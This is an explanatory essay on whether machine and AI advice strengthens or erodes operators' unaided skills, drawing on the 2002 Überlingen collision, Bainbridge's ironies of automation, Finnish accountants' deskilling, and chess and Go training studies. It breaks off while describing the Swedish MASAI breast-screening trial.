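# Does machine advice build operator competence or dependence? Skill retention, habit formation and training for human-AI crews

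## Machine advice, operator skill and how the two are measured

Advisory systems are machines that recommend, flag or predict while a person decides and acts. For example, an alert on a radar screen warns a controller that two aircraft are converging, or a program highlights a possible tumour on a scan and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. Many newer systems use AI. Researchers in psychology, medicine and engineering study how months or years of such help affect people's own ability. They measure aided performance, which is how well an operator does with the advice available, and unaided performance, which is how well the same operator does with it switched off.

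On the night of 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller in Zurich lost one of these aids, a conflict alert, in the middle of a shift. The alert was ordinary software with no AI, and it displayed a visual warning two minutes before two aircraft were due to come too close. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) found in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the visual alert was off from about 21:18 Universal Time, while technicians were reworking the radar system. Nobody explained this to the controller. A memorandum announced that the radar would run in a fallback mode, but neither the memorandum nor the system manager's spoken briefing specified what that mode lacked.

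The Zurich controller was covering two workstations alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. A late Airbus and a faulty telephone line distracted him while a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 closed on each other at the same height. To keep them properly apart, he had to order the Tupolev to descend by 21:33:49, but he gave the order a minute later. The conflict alert was working at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, where it had gone off at 21:33:24. Controllers there tried eleven times to ring Zurich but could not get through. The Tupolev's crew followed his late order to descend, although their onboard collision-avoidance system was telling them to climb. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, and all 71 people on board died.

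The BFU investigators saw no reason for general doubt about the operator's competence, and they judged that he would easily have resolved the conflict if he had noticed it earlier. The accident therefore shows an operator doing badly without his aid, but not how years of working with its alerts had affected his skill. Does working with machine advice strengthen or weaken what people can do without it, and how can we tell?

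### Systems that advise and systems that act

An autopilot keeps the wings level and can land the aircraft, and the pilot is not flying while it does so. An advisory system leaves the last step to the operator, who still has to look at the radar or the scan and choose. Most of what researchers know about skill over many years comes from machines that act for the operator, because those machines have been around longer. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) call the autopilot perhaps the most studied case of automation's effect on the mind, and say they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill. Studies have appeared since, but none can yet have followed an operator through a career.

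We can only infer whether the autopilot evidence applies to AI assistants. Macnamara and colleagues expect that it does, and that the loss of skill will be worse. Skills that depend on thinking fade faster than mostly physical skills, and AI assistants take over the thinking by recognising patterns, weighing outcomes and often steering the user to a particular action. However, a radiologist with an AI assistant still reads every scan, so she keeps some practice that a pilot in automated cruise does not get. How much she keeps depends partly on whether she forms her own opinion before the machine's marks appear.

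The label can also mislead in the other direction. The collision-avoidance system aboard the two aircraft over Germany issued "resolution advisories", and a pilot had to fly the manoeuvre by hand. Yet the BFU investigators concluded that the only acceptable response to such an advisory is to comply at once. A pilot under that rule practises handling the aircraft but not judging traffic. The medical review *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* places clinical tasks on a continuum from human-centred practice to full automation, which is more accurate than sorting them into two categories. The effect on skill depends on which mental steps the operator still takes.

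Unlike a classic autopilot, which gives the same result for the same input, an AI advisory system may be adaptive, meaning that its behaviour changes over time through updates, learning or adjustment to its user. An operator's knowledge of where an adaptive system goes wrong can therefore be out of date after an update.

### Performance during practice and learning that lasts

Psychologists had a version of this measurement problem long before AI. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as the relatively permanent change that lets a person retain a skill and use it in new settings. Performance is what an observer can measure during or right after practice. It fluctuates for temporary reasons, and one can rise while the other falls.

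One experiment they review, by Baker in 1968, is close to the case of machine advice. People learned to track a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding their movements and some without. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, with no guidance for anyone, the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. Earlier studies had found that guidance helped, but they had used very short retention intervals (the time between last practising a skill and being tested on it). Baker's result shows that the timing of a test can change which group does better, but tracking a target is too different from making a diagnosis for the result to be used to estimate the size of an AI effect.

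Poor performance can also mask learning. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik let rats wander a maze for ten days with no food at the end, and the rats made about as many errors as a group that never got food there. Once food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors dropped almost immediately to the level of rats that had been fed there from the start, which showed that they had been learning the maze during the days without food.

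Aided performance is also hard to interpret because it measures the operator and the machine together. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 tumours on her own and 90 with software. A year later, after a software update, she finds 95 with its help. Her unaided score could by then have risen to 85, stayed at 80 or fallen to 70, and we cannot tell which from the aided score alone.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had adults solve a puzzle from the board game Connect Four or Othello with a chat assistant, then solve similar puzzles alone. The researchers supplied the assistant with the best next move at every turn and let it give answers on request, so a player could do very well by copying. Players who asked outright for solutions tended to do worse on the unaided puzzles (ρ = −0.22, on a scale from −1 to 1), while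 players who explained their own reasoning in the chat tended to do better (ρ = +0.36). These correlations do not prove that the way of asking caused the difference. The unaided puzzles came in the same session, so the result concerns what people carried from one puzzle to the next and provides little evidence about lasting skill. Copied and reasoned moves count the same in an aided score, so researchers cannot distinguish the two kinds of player from that score alone.

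Operators can also mistake their performance with AI assistance for their own skill. People who stop doing a job know they are out of practice. But as Macnamara and colleagues point out, a surgeon who operates every week with an AI assistant sees a run of successful operations and has little reason to wonder how they would have gone without it.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and upskilling

Deskilling is the loss of a skill an operator once had. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

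Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the aid did the work during training. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second-year resident, a doctor in specialist training, who had an AI-written patient note that was flawless in structure and detail but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. One case proves little, but a doctor who finished training still unable to explain that reasoning would be an example of never-skilling.

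Upskilling is a gain in unaided performance that comes from using the aid. Suppose a junior radiologist keeps missing a certain type of hairline fracture, works for six months with software that marks it, and then finds it on unmarked scans. If colleagues who trained without the software still miss it, her improvement counts as upskilling.

Medical writers often add mis-skilling, which Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) define in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* as the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour by an AI system's errors or bias. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that it can happen at any stage of a career, whenever someone absorbs faulty output without checking it.

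Deskilling, never-skilling and upskilling each require a different comparison, and arguments in this field often go wrong by mixing these up. To show deskilling, a researcher needs the operator's earlier unaided score. For never-skilling there is no earlier score, so the researcher has to compare trainees with people who learned without the aid. A trainee can improve every month and still end up well short of that group. To show upskilling, the researcher needs a gain beyond what practice alone would have produced. In the experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), some users of an AI assistant received feedback meant to make them think about when to hand work over. On the unaided test, they scored close to people who had never had the AI, which suggests they avoided harm but doesn't show upskilling.

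### When operators need the skill

If machine advice were always available and always right, it would matter little whether operators kept their unaided skill. Macnamara and colleagues accept that maintaining the human skill may be unnecessary where AI is nearly perfect in nearly all circumstances. Unaided skill matters on three occasions.

When the aid is absent, as it was in Zurich, the operator has to do the whole task and has a chance of knowing this if someone tells them.

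Working with an aid that is wrong requires a different skill from working without one, because the operator has to maintain an independent judgement while the advice is still on the screen. Automation bias is following machine advice when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. In one study that Abdulnour and colleagues cite, more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers a language model gave to clinical cases. Testing the students without the model would not have measured this weakness, because a student may reason well alone and still accept a fluent wrong answer.

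A case may also lie outside what the aid was built for. Macnamara and colleagues give the example of a new virus with unforeseen symptoms, which no system has had data to train on. Autopilots typically disengage outside their normal limits and hand control back to the pilot, who then knows that something has changed. An AI system, however, may keep producing plausible advice.

The harm from a decline in skill therefore depends on how often these occasions arise. If an operator gets a share A of cases right with the aid and a share U without it, and has to manage alone in a share p of cases, overall performance is (1 − p)A + pU. When the aid raises an operator's accuracy from 85% to 95%, but long use lowers unaided accuracy to 70%, the operator still does better overall than before having the aid as long as p is below 40%. This crude calculation treats all errors as equally serious and assumes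 that the cases in which the aid fails are no harder than the rest, which is doubtful for a new virus. Still, it shows why people can agree that a skill has declined and disagree about whether to worry.

### Why an unaided score falls

If a researcher switches the aid off and the operator's score drops, the drop has three possible explanations. The most obvious is loss of skill, meaning that the operator no longer knows how to do the task or does it worse.

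Operators may perform badly because their attention lapses. The Zurich controller knew how to separate two aircraft but was looking elsewhere. Over a longer period, such lapses can become complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Reduced effort can also hurt performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After working with AI, people did worse without it and were more likely to give up, which can lower their scores even on problems they know how to solve. Reduced effort or attention could also help explain the results of the Polish colonoscopy study, which has become the best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors. Its authors, quoted by Lenharo, wrote of clinicians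 becoming "less motivated, less focused" without the AI.

The operator may instead have come to depend on the aid's cues when searching, even though their judgement is intact. A radiologist who has learned to start wherever the software draws a box may still classify a tumour well once she is looking at it, but without the box she does not know where to look.

Lost skill calls for practice, lapsed attention calls for better staffing or for someone to say that the alert is off, and an operator who depends on cues needs to get used to searching without them. The medical literature does not always distinguish these problems. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, finds accounts that use "deskilling" to mean atrophy from disuse, judgement distorted by too much trust, or falling back on approving whatever the machine proposes. Germenis adds that doctors may keep their diagnostic skill in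 full and still find that it no longer fits the job, because they learned it on the old disease categories and precision medicine regroups patients by molecular markers and predicted risk.

### Three views

One view is that advice reduces skill because operators hand mental steps such as remembering, searching or judging to the device (cognitive offloading) and lose the ability to do them unaided. Another is that advice teaches operators by showing them things they would have missed. A third is that the joint result of a human-AI crew matters more than what its human members could do alone. Such a crew consists of one or more operators and an AI system that share a task and responsibility for checking each other's work.

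Holders of the first two views disagree about three questions of fact: whether people keep thinking when an answer is available, whether an experienced doctor and a beginner respond to advice in the same way, and whether gains or losses seen in an afternoon's experiment last for months. Holders of the third view can accept either side's answers. They disagree with the other two groups about how often the crew will have to rely on its human members, and whether people who rarely work alone will notice in time that they have to.

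## The view that advice wears skill away

Many people who work with machine advice expect it to erode their skills. Lenharo cites a 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that they would lose their skills by over-relying on AI. The survey measured worry, not actual skill loss. The argument behind the worry is much older than AI assistants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made it about operators who monitored automatic controls in industrial plants.

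### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers automate a plant partly because they think the operator is unreliable and slow. They automate the tasks they can specify, which are mostly routine, and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic control and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that the operator has stopped using. An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. When a physical skill goes unused, the sense of how much to adjust and when fades especially quickly, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice when taking over. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, because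 she thought operators learn how a plant behaves only by applying what they know and seeing the results.

The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time for this.

Automation leaves operators with the hard cases. They take over because something has gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation has worn away their skill, and correcting their own clumsy adjustments adds to their work.

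Watching the machine does little to keep the operator ready. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so the plant needs automatic alarms. Bainbridge then asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working properly. Nineteen years later, the controller in Zurich did not know that his alarm system was off.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She based this on other people's studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, and did not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly.

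### From machines that act to machines that advise

Bainbridge's paradox concerns people who are no longer in continuous control, so it does not directly apply to people who take advice but still handle every case. Macnamara and colleagues supply a missing step by arguing that a person can stop practising part of a task while continuing to do the rest.

A radiologist who starts from the software's marks, for example, still practises working out what a spot is but gets much less practice at finding one. A doctor who uses a chat assistant that proposes a diagnosis still examines the patient, but then judges the proposed diagnosis instead of coming up with one.

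Bainbridge anticipated this in a short passage on computer advice. She expected operators who follow advice to react more slowly than if they had worked out the actions themselves, and to get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She was similarly concerned that a display that is effortless to read may teach operators little about the plant, because people remember best what they have had to think through.

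Tsim and colleagues point out that each decision to delegate may be reasonable and even efficient, while together these decisions erode the skill. Employers also have reasons to let this happen. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI does a task better than the worker but sometimes fails. Keeping the worker involved lowers output now but preserves skill for when the AI fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm has less reason to preserve the worker's skill. The model assumes that unused skill erodes, so it can explain why a firm would tolerate the loss but is no evidence that the loss occurs.

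The analogy with Bainbridge's plants is weakest on knowledge of the current situation. Her operator comes to an emergency without knowing the plant's current state, whereas the radiologist is already looking at the scan when the software misses something. Help with one step can also free people to think about another. Bainbridge herself cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots on autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies. The researchers suggested that the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things in an emergency.

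Supporters of the erosion view can answer the first objection. When the software misses a tumour, there is no mark on the scan, so the radiologist has to search for it herself, which is the skill she has practised least. By mid-2026 there was little evidence on whether she had actually lost that skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists one contested observational study (the Polish colonoscopy study), a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings in support of the erosion view. It also cites a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way.

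### The accountants who lost their software

Companies seldom withdraw a system that works well, so researchers rarely see what its users can do without it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues found an exception while interviewing accountants at a Finnish company about automation in general. They described it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and more fully in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

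The software managed fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars, whose cost a company writes off over several years. Finnish rules allow a company to write off one amount in its accounts and another for tax, and accountants have to track the difference. The accountants entered an asset's price and a depreciation plan, and the software calculated both sets of figures, kept them consistent and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask, and one accountant pasted these into her replies.

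The program went beyond advice and did the whole calculation. But the accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, much like a doctor who signs a diagnosis that a machine has drafted. They began to submit the reports without examining them. The program could explain its calculations, but they rarely looked at the explanations. The company sent one accountant on outside courses to keep the others' knowledge up to date. Another accountant said, "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself." She recalled often tuning out of the internal training because the software would apply the new rules anyway.

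The 2018 paper gives the period of use as over a decade, and Lenharo repeats that figure. The 2023 study corrects it to seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

In 2015 the company's managers replaced the program with a general accounting system because they wanted all departments on one platform. The new system had no functions specific to fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. The colleague who had attended the courses left soon afterwards. The others could not list the functions they needed because they did not know everything the old program had done. Among other things, it had allocated the depreciation differences to the assets. Nobody took over this task, and the omission came to light after clients and the tax agency asked why balance sheets did not match. Two years of allocations were missing. On several other occasions the accountants did not know how to calculate or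 report a depreciation.

To recover, the company first hired consultants from the software's maker, who traced the missing differences. The accountants opened old client records in the discontinued program and worked backwards from its figures to its method. They studied the regulations, solved example cases in workshops and wrote manuals for one another. They also took courses at the Chamber of Commerce, which managers now made compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. One accountant who had handled fixed assets on the side was now spending most of her time on them, and she disliked the change.

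The case offers detailed evidence of deskilling, but from a small sample. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss first-hand, and nobody ever tested the accountants' skills. Two of the four had joined the department around the time the software arrived. According to the 2018 paper, one of the accountants had never managed fixed assets without it, so hers is a case of never-skilling.

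The case is better evidence of how a loss of skill can stay hidden. For seven years the reports were correct and the tax office had few questions, so neither the accountants nor their managers had reason to look for a problem. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. Relying on the software made the work easier, and the accountants became complacent and stopped checking and learning. As their skill fell, the work became harder to do by hand, which gave them another reason to rely on the software. Managers also saw no need to enforce training because the results were good.

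Office software does not always wear skill away. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which auditors who had long used decision aids knew less about their work, but they also cite a study by Sayed in which company-wide planning software caused no deskilling. One explanation they offer is that knowledge is more likely to decline when no other mental work replaces the work the software removes.

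### When the people who can check the machine retire

The accountants recovered with help from people who still understood the old method, including the software maker's consultants. A company whose experts had all retired would have had a harder time. In 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring automated plants, Bainbridge reported a concern that those plants depended on skills "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

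This version of the argument holds that an organisation can lose a skill even if no individual forgets it. Senior staff who learned the job by hand are good at catching the machine's errors, so the arrangement looks safe. Their successors learn the job with the machine switched on, so the organisation loses the skill when the senior staff retire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which carry out tasks with less human involvement than machine advisers do. People need solid knowledge of a field to step in when an agent fails, and those who have always used agents may never acquire it.

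*The Capability Transfer* (2026) tries to quantify the effect. In its baseline scenario, the rate at which juniors become senior staff falls to 36% of its former level by 2035. The estimate assumes that people become senior by practising on work that AI does not cover. The fall would be smaller if juniors can also learn from the work it does cover.

Skill could decline across generations even if companies hired as many juniors as before. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to put into words. When machines take over more of the routine work, the best experts need fewer novices. The novices they no longer hire go to less skilled experts, who can now find staff and start producing. Output rises immediately, but part of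 the next generation learns from worse teachers and later teaches others. Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against future know-how, so they can offer only their labour, which the machines have made less valuable.

The effect reverses if automation saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, since young workers' employment has been weaker in occupations more exposed to AI. But that evidence does not yet cover the affected juniors' next jobs, so it does not show whether they are learning from worse teachers.

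### What the view predicts

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) expresses the erosion view as a simple model. A person's skill *s*, which lies between 0 and 1, grows at a rate of *a*(1 − *s*) while they work unaided and shrinks at a rate of *ds* while they rely on AI, where *a* is the speed of learning and *d* the speed of erosion. An expert who starts relying on AI therefore loses skill fastest at the beginning.

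People in the model tend to copy colleagues who are doing better. Once everyone relies on AI, someone who gives it up starts with almost no skill and has to become good enough for others to copy before being tempted back to it. Whether unaided work can spread again depends on how quickly people relearn the skill, not how quickly they lost it. In one version, people return to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work drops below about 32% of an expert's. If they relearn twice as fast, they return once it drops below 49%. Lambiotte assumes erosion rather than testing for it, but the model shows why researchers should measure recovery as well as loss. Frimpong (2026) notes in *AI Debris* that organisations that withdraw an AI system often assume the missing skills will come back naturally.

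If advice wears skill away, operators who have used an aid for longer, or on a larger share of their cases, should score lower without it than they used to, and their unaided scores should have dropped further than those of colleagues who used it less. If a group used an aid heavily for years and its unaided scores held steady, that would count against the view.

Scores should also recover with practice. Tsim and colleagues regard deskilling as the easiest of the harms to reverse in principle, because people can resume the practice they gave up. The pace of recovery would help distinguish lost skill from lapsed attention. A controller can watch more closely as soon as someone tells him that his alert is off, whereas the accountants needed months of work. Scores that return to normal on the first day without the aid would suggest that the skill was never lost.

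Finally, scores should fall most on the steps that the aid takes over. A radiologist whose software marks suspicious spots should get worse at finding tumours but stay about as good at telling harmless ones from dangerous ones. If her software only classifies spots she has found, the reverse should happen. Of the predicted results, this one would be the hardest to explain another way, because tiredness, low morale or a run of difficult patients would probably lower both scores.

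## The view that advice teaches

People who think advice teaches would instead expect the radiologist whose software marks suspicious spots to find more tumours on her own after some hundreds of scans. Each mark on a spot she overlooked shows her what she tends to miss. The medical review *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* calls this "micro-learning", in which a clinician has to confirm or override every suggestion and each decision exercises her reasoning.

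The review treats deskilling as a legitimate worry only once a machine does a whole task by itself. But Macnamara and colleagues point out that a person can stop practising one step while still doing the rest. The review's evidence on trainees is also weak, because the radiology residents it cites made fewer errors with the tool switched on, which doesn't show that they learned from it. Better evidence comes from chess and Go, where players train with machines and then compete without them.

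### How advice could teach

Many operators find out late, or never, whether they were right. A radiologist who dismisses a shadow may not hear of the patient again. Within seconds, advisory software gives her a second opinion to compare with her own. If she called a spot harmless and the software marks it, she can look again, notice the irregular edge she ignored, and give edges more weight next time. She learns this way only if she has a judgement of her own to compare, the software is right more often than she is when they disagree, and she looks for the reason, because accepting the mark and moving on corrects one scan but teaches her little.

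A machine adviser can also know more than the local teacher. Apprentices pick up their teachers' habits, including the bad ones, and in Ide's model of the economy novices suffer when they lose access to the best experts. A machine that outperforms those experts could teach every novice at once. It could also teach the experts, who sometimes stick with a familiar solution when a better one is available.

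The third advantage is variety, since people in one hospital or chess club see only the patients or opponents who come there. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, argue that good human training partners are scarce because each can practise with only one learner at a time and gains little from playing someone weaker. A machine can play anyone at any hour. Similarly, a diagnostic program could point out a rare disease that nobody in a small hospital would recognise.

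### Chess computers in Western Europe and the Soviet Union

Gaessler and Piezunka tested the effect of machine training partners on about 20,000 chess players, using more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but Soviet players had practically no access to them until 1989. Western players pulled ahead between those dates and lost their advantage afterwards, as we would expect if training with the computers improved their play.

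Access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating by about 11 points on average. Elo ratings go up with wins and down with losses; a novice has about 800 and the world champion close to 2,900. Eleven points made a player about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent. The gain is small, but Gaessler and Piezunka knew only whether a player's region had chess computers, so the average includes people who never used one and probably understates the effect on those who did.

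Much else differed between Western Europe and the Soviet Union, so the dates alone would be weak evidence. But only players weaker than the best machine on sale that year gained, whereas a general improvement in Western chess would probably have helped stronger players too. Gains were also larger in countries with few chess events, as we would expect if the computer was replacing a scarce human partner. A direct measure of move quality showed an effect in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

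Players from regions with chess computers were, however, less likely to turn an opponent's blunder into a win. The computers played consistently, whereas human opponents blunder when they are tired or distracted.

These early computers were mostly opponents that answered a player's moves but did not recommend better ones. The study is therefore evidence for practice with a machine more than for advice, and Go provides a closer test of advice.

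### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Programs stronger than any human became publicly available in 2017, and professionals began to study with them. These programs list the best moves in any position and estimate the chance of winning after each. Tournament rules forbid using them during a match, so professional games show how well players perform unaided.

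Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they had a program choose the best alternative and calculated

quality = 100 − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the human's move).

If the program's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97. Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17.

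The players had evidently learned something they could use in new positions, though memorising the program's moves may have helped. To test whether memorisation explained the improvement, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched the program's choice, and the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before, so players could hardly have memorised the right reply. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

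They also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made its sequence historically new, and found that it began to come earlier. Before the strong programs arrived, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, which cut the gap to roughly 0.09. Novel moves were still no better than familiar ones on average, but they were no longer much worse.

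Choi, Kang and colleagues found a similar jump in 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019 (*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, 2023, revised 2025). In the first thirty moves of a game, professionals' moves had averaged 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best. After February 2017, when the first publicly available program of this strength came out, the gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones.

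Neither team knew who had used the programs or how much, and no group of professionals went without them. Choi and colleagues assumed that younger players used them more, which is plausible but only an indirect measure of use. Still, without the programs it is hard to explain why players suddenly improved after decades of little change and why more of their moves matched the program's top choice.

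### When amateurs choose their own feedback

On the free chess site Lichess, ordinary players can ask a program called Stockfish to grade every move of a finished game and show better ones. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) followed about 52,000 players through up to 50 games each against computer opponents. Players asked for the analysis after 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses.

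Feedback on losses was associated with better play later, and feedback on wins with slightly worse play. But the average effect of feedback was zero once Riedl and Bogert adjusted for motivation, because more motivated players asked for more feedback and would have improved anyway.

This result is a reason not to compare people who choose to use an aid with people who don't, but it is weaker evidence that feedback fails to teach. The adjustment relies partly on when each player first discovered the analysis feature, and keen players probably discover it sooner. Players who completed 50 games took 53 days on average, while the Go professionals had years.

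Riedl and Bogert also found that feedback made players more alike. The variety of openings on the site fell after updates to the analysis feature and rose after unrelated updates. This can happen alongside the novelty in professional Go, because players who learn from the same program may leave the old sequences earlier and still end up with the same few favourites. If every radiologist in a country learned from the same software, they might all improve and still miss the same things.

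### What games have that operators often lack

A game of Go has a winner, and a program can estimate how much each move hurt the player's chances. Information about outcomes is less complete in medicine. Doctors usually biopsy only spots that look suspicious, so they rarely check a spot that both the radiologist and her software passed over.

Players also get a lot of repetition, whereas a controller may work for years without facing a conflict like the one over Germany in 2002. Players' mistakes do little harm, so they can try a strange move, lose, and study the game that evening. A doctor who tested a hunch by leaving a tumour in place could harm the patient.

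What operators learn also depends on the adviser. Go professionals know that the program is stronger than they are, and the rules of Go stay the same. An operator whose adviser makes systematic errors may learn those errors, which is the mis-skilling that medical writers worry about.

Customer support has some of a game's advantages for learning, because agents handle many similar cases and quickly see how customers react. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during live chats. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant, and those who had worked with it kept some of that gain during outages. The study covered one firm and the researchers did not assign the outages at random, but it suggests that advice can teach outside a game.

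### The guidance hypothesis

Research on how people learn movements gives a reason to doubt that more feedback is always better. In *Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning* (1984), Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed decades of experiments in which people practised a movement and were told how far off they were. Feedback after every attempt improved performance during practice, which researchers had often taken as proof of better learning. But in later tests without feedback, people who had received less of it during practice often did as well or better.

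Salmoni and colleagues proposed that feedback acts as guidance. A learner who hears after every attempt that she was too slow can fix the next attempt without working out for herself what went wrong. She never learns to sense her own errors, so her performance suffers when the feedback stops.

Later experiments tested this directly. In 1989 Schmidt, Young, Swinnen and Shapiro had people practise a timed arm movement and gave them their results after every attempt, or in batches covering 5, 10 or 15 attempts. Longer batches made performance worse during practice. In a test without feedback two days later, people were more accurate the longer their batches had been. Winstein and Schmidt found in 1990 that people who got feedback on half their attempts, most of it early on, did better a day later than people who got it every time. Swinnen and colleagues reported in the same year that delaying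 feedback by even a few seconds helped, apparently because people used the pause to judge their own movement.

Two later findings limit the hypothesis. Wulf and Shea argued in a 2002 review that results from simple movements often fail to carry over to complex ones. On a ski simulator, for example, learners did better with feedback on every attempt than on half of them. A beginner at a difficult task may not be able to interpret her own errors, and reading scans is surely closer in complexity to skiing than to moving a lever.

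Guadagnoli and Kohl found in 2001 that the effect of constant feedback depends on whether learners estimate their own error before receiving it. They asked some people to do this after each attempt and others not to. On a test without feedback the next day, constant feedback had produced the best results among those who estimated and the worst among those who did not.

This helps to reconcile the hypothesis with the evidence from Go. A professional plays a whole game, making over a hundred decisions alone, before looking at what the program would have done. That resembles the batched feedback in the 1989 experiment. Software that marks a scan before the radiologist has looked at it cannot be giving her feedback, because she has not yet made an attempt. It is closer to the physical guidance that backfired in Baker's joystick experiment.

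Teachers face the same choice between helping and holding back. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) describes this choice, known as the assistance dilemma, as a core challenge in education research.

### What the teaching view predicts

If advice teaches, operators who use it should improve their unaided scores more than colleagues who get the same practice without it. The gain should still be present weeks or months later. It should also carry over to cases the operator has never seen, as it did with the later moves in Go. It should be largest for people whom the machine outperforms, because a specialist who is better than her software has little to learn from it.

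Gains should be largest where operators attempt a case before seeing the advice. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani came close to testing this in a 12-week experiment, described on their project page *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. They randomly assigned chess-club members to two versions of a training program. Both versions alerted players when a position contained an especially good move, let them look for it, and showed the answer if they missed it. One version also had a button that revealed the best move on request. Players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained weeks later. All the players had AI help and regular coaching, so the experiment shows that players improved less with the button, but not how much they learned from the feedback.

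The Othello study by Li and colleagues included a group without AI. Players who had used the assistant finished their unaided puzzles with an average of only 0.25 more discs out of 64 than that group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who had explained their own thinking in at least 40% of their messages finished 1.78 discs ahead of the group without AI, but they chose to work that way, so they may have been more thoughtful players to begin with.

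If radiologists always read the scan before seeing the software's accurate marks and still improved no more than colleagues who had no software, that would be strong evidence against the view that advice teaches.

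## The view that the joint result matters more than unaided skill

People who hold this view think the other two views focus on the wrong measurement. Patients and passengers depend on what the operator and the machine achieve together, so a fall in unaided skill matters only if it makes that joint result worse. For example, a woman with a breast tumour needs someone to notice it on her mammogram, and it makes little difference to her whether the radiologist could have noticed it without software.

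The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah makes this case in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?* (2025). He accepts that the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study got worse at finding growths when they worked without their software. But he cites pooled data from 24,000 patients in which AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20%, and he thinks doctors would be irresponsible to refuse such help out of pride.

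### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence for this view comes from a trial called MASAI. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which AI software first gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious spots. Two radiologists then read the scans with the highest score, and one read the rest.

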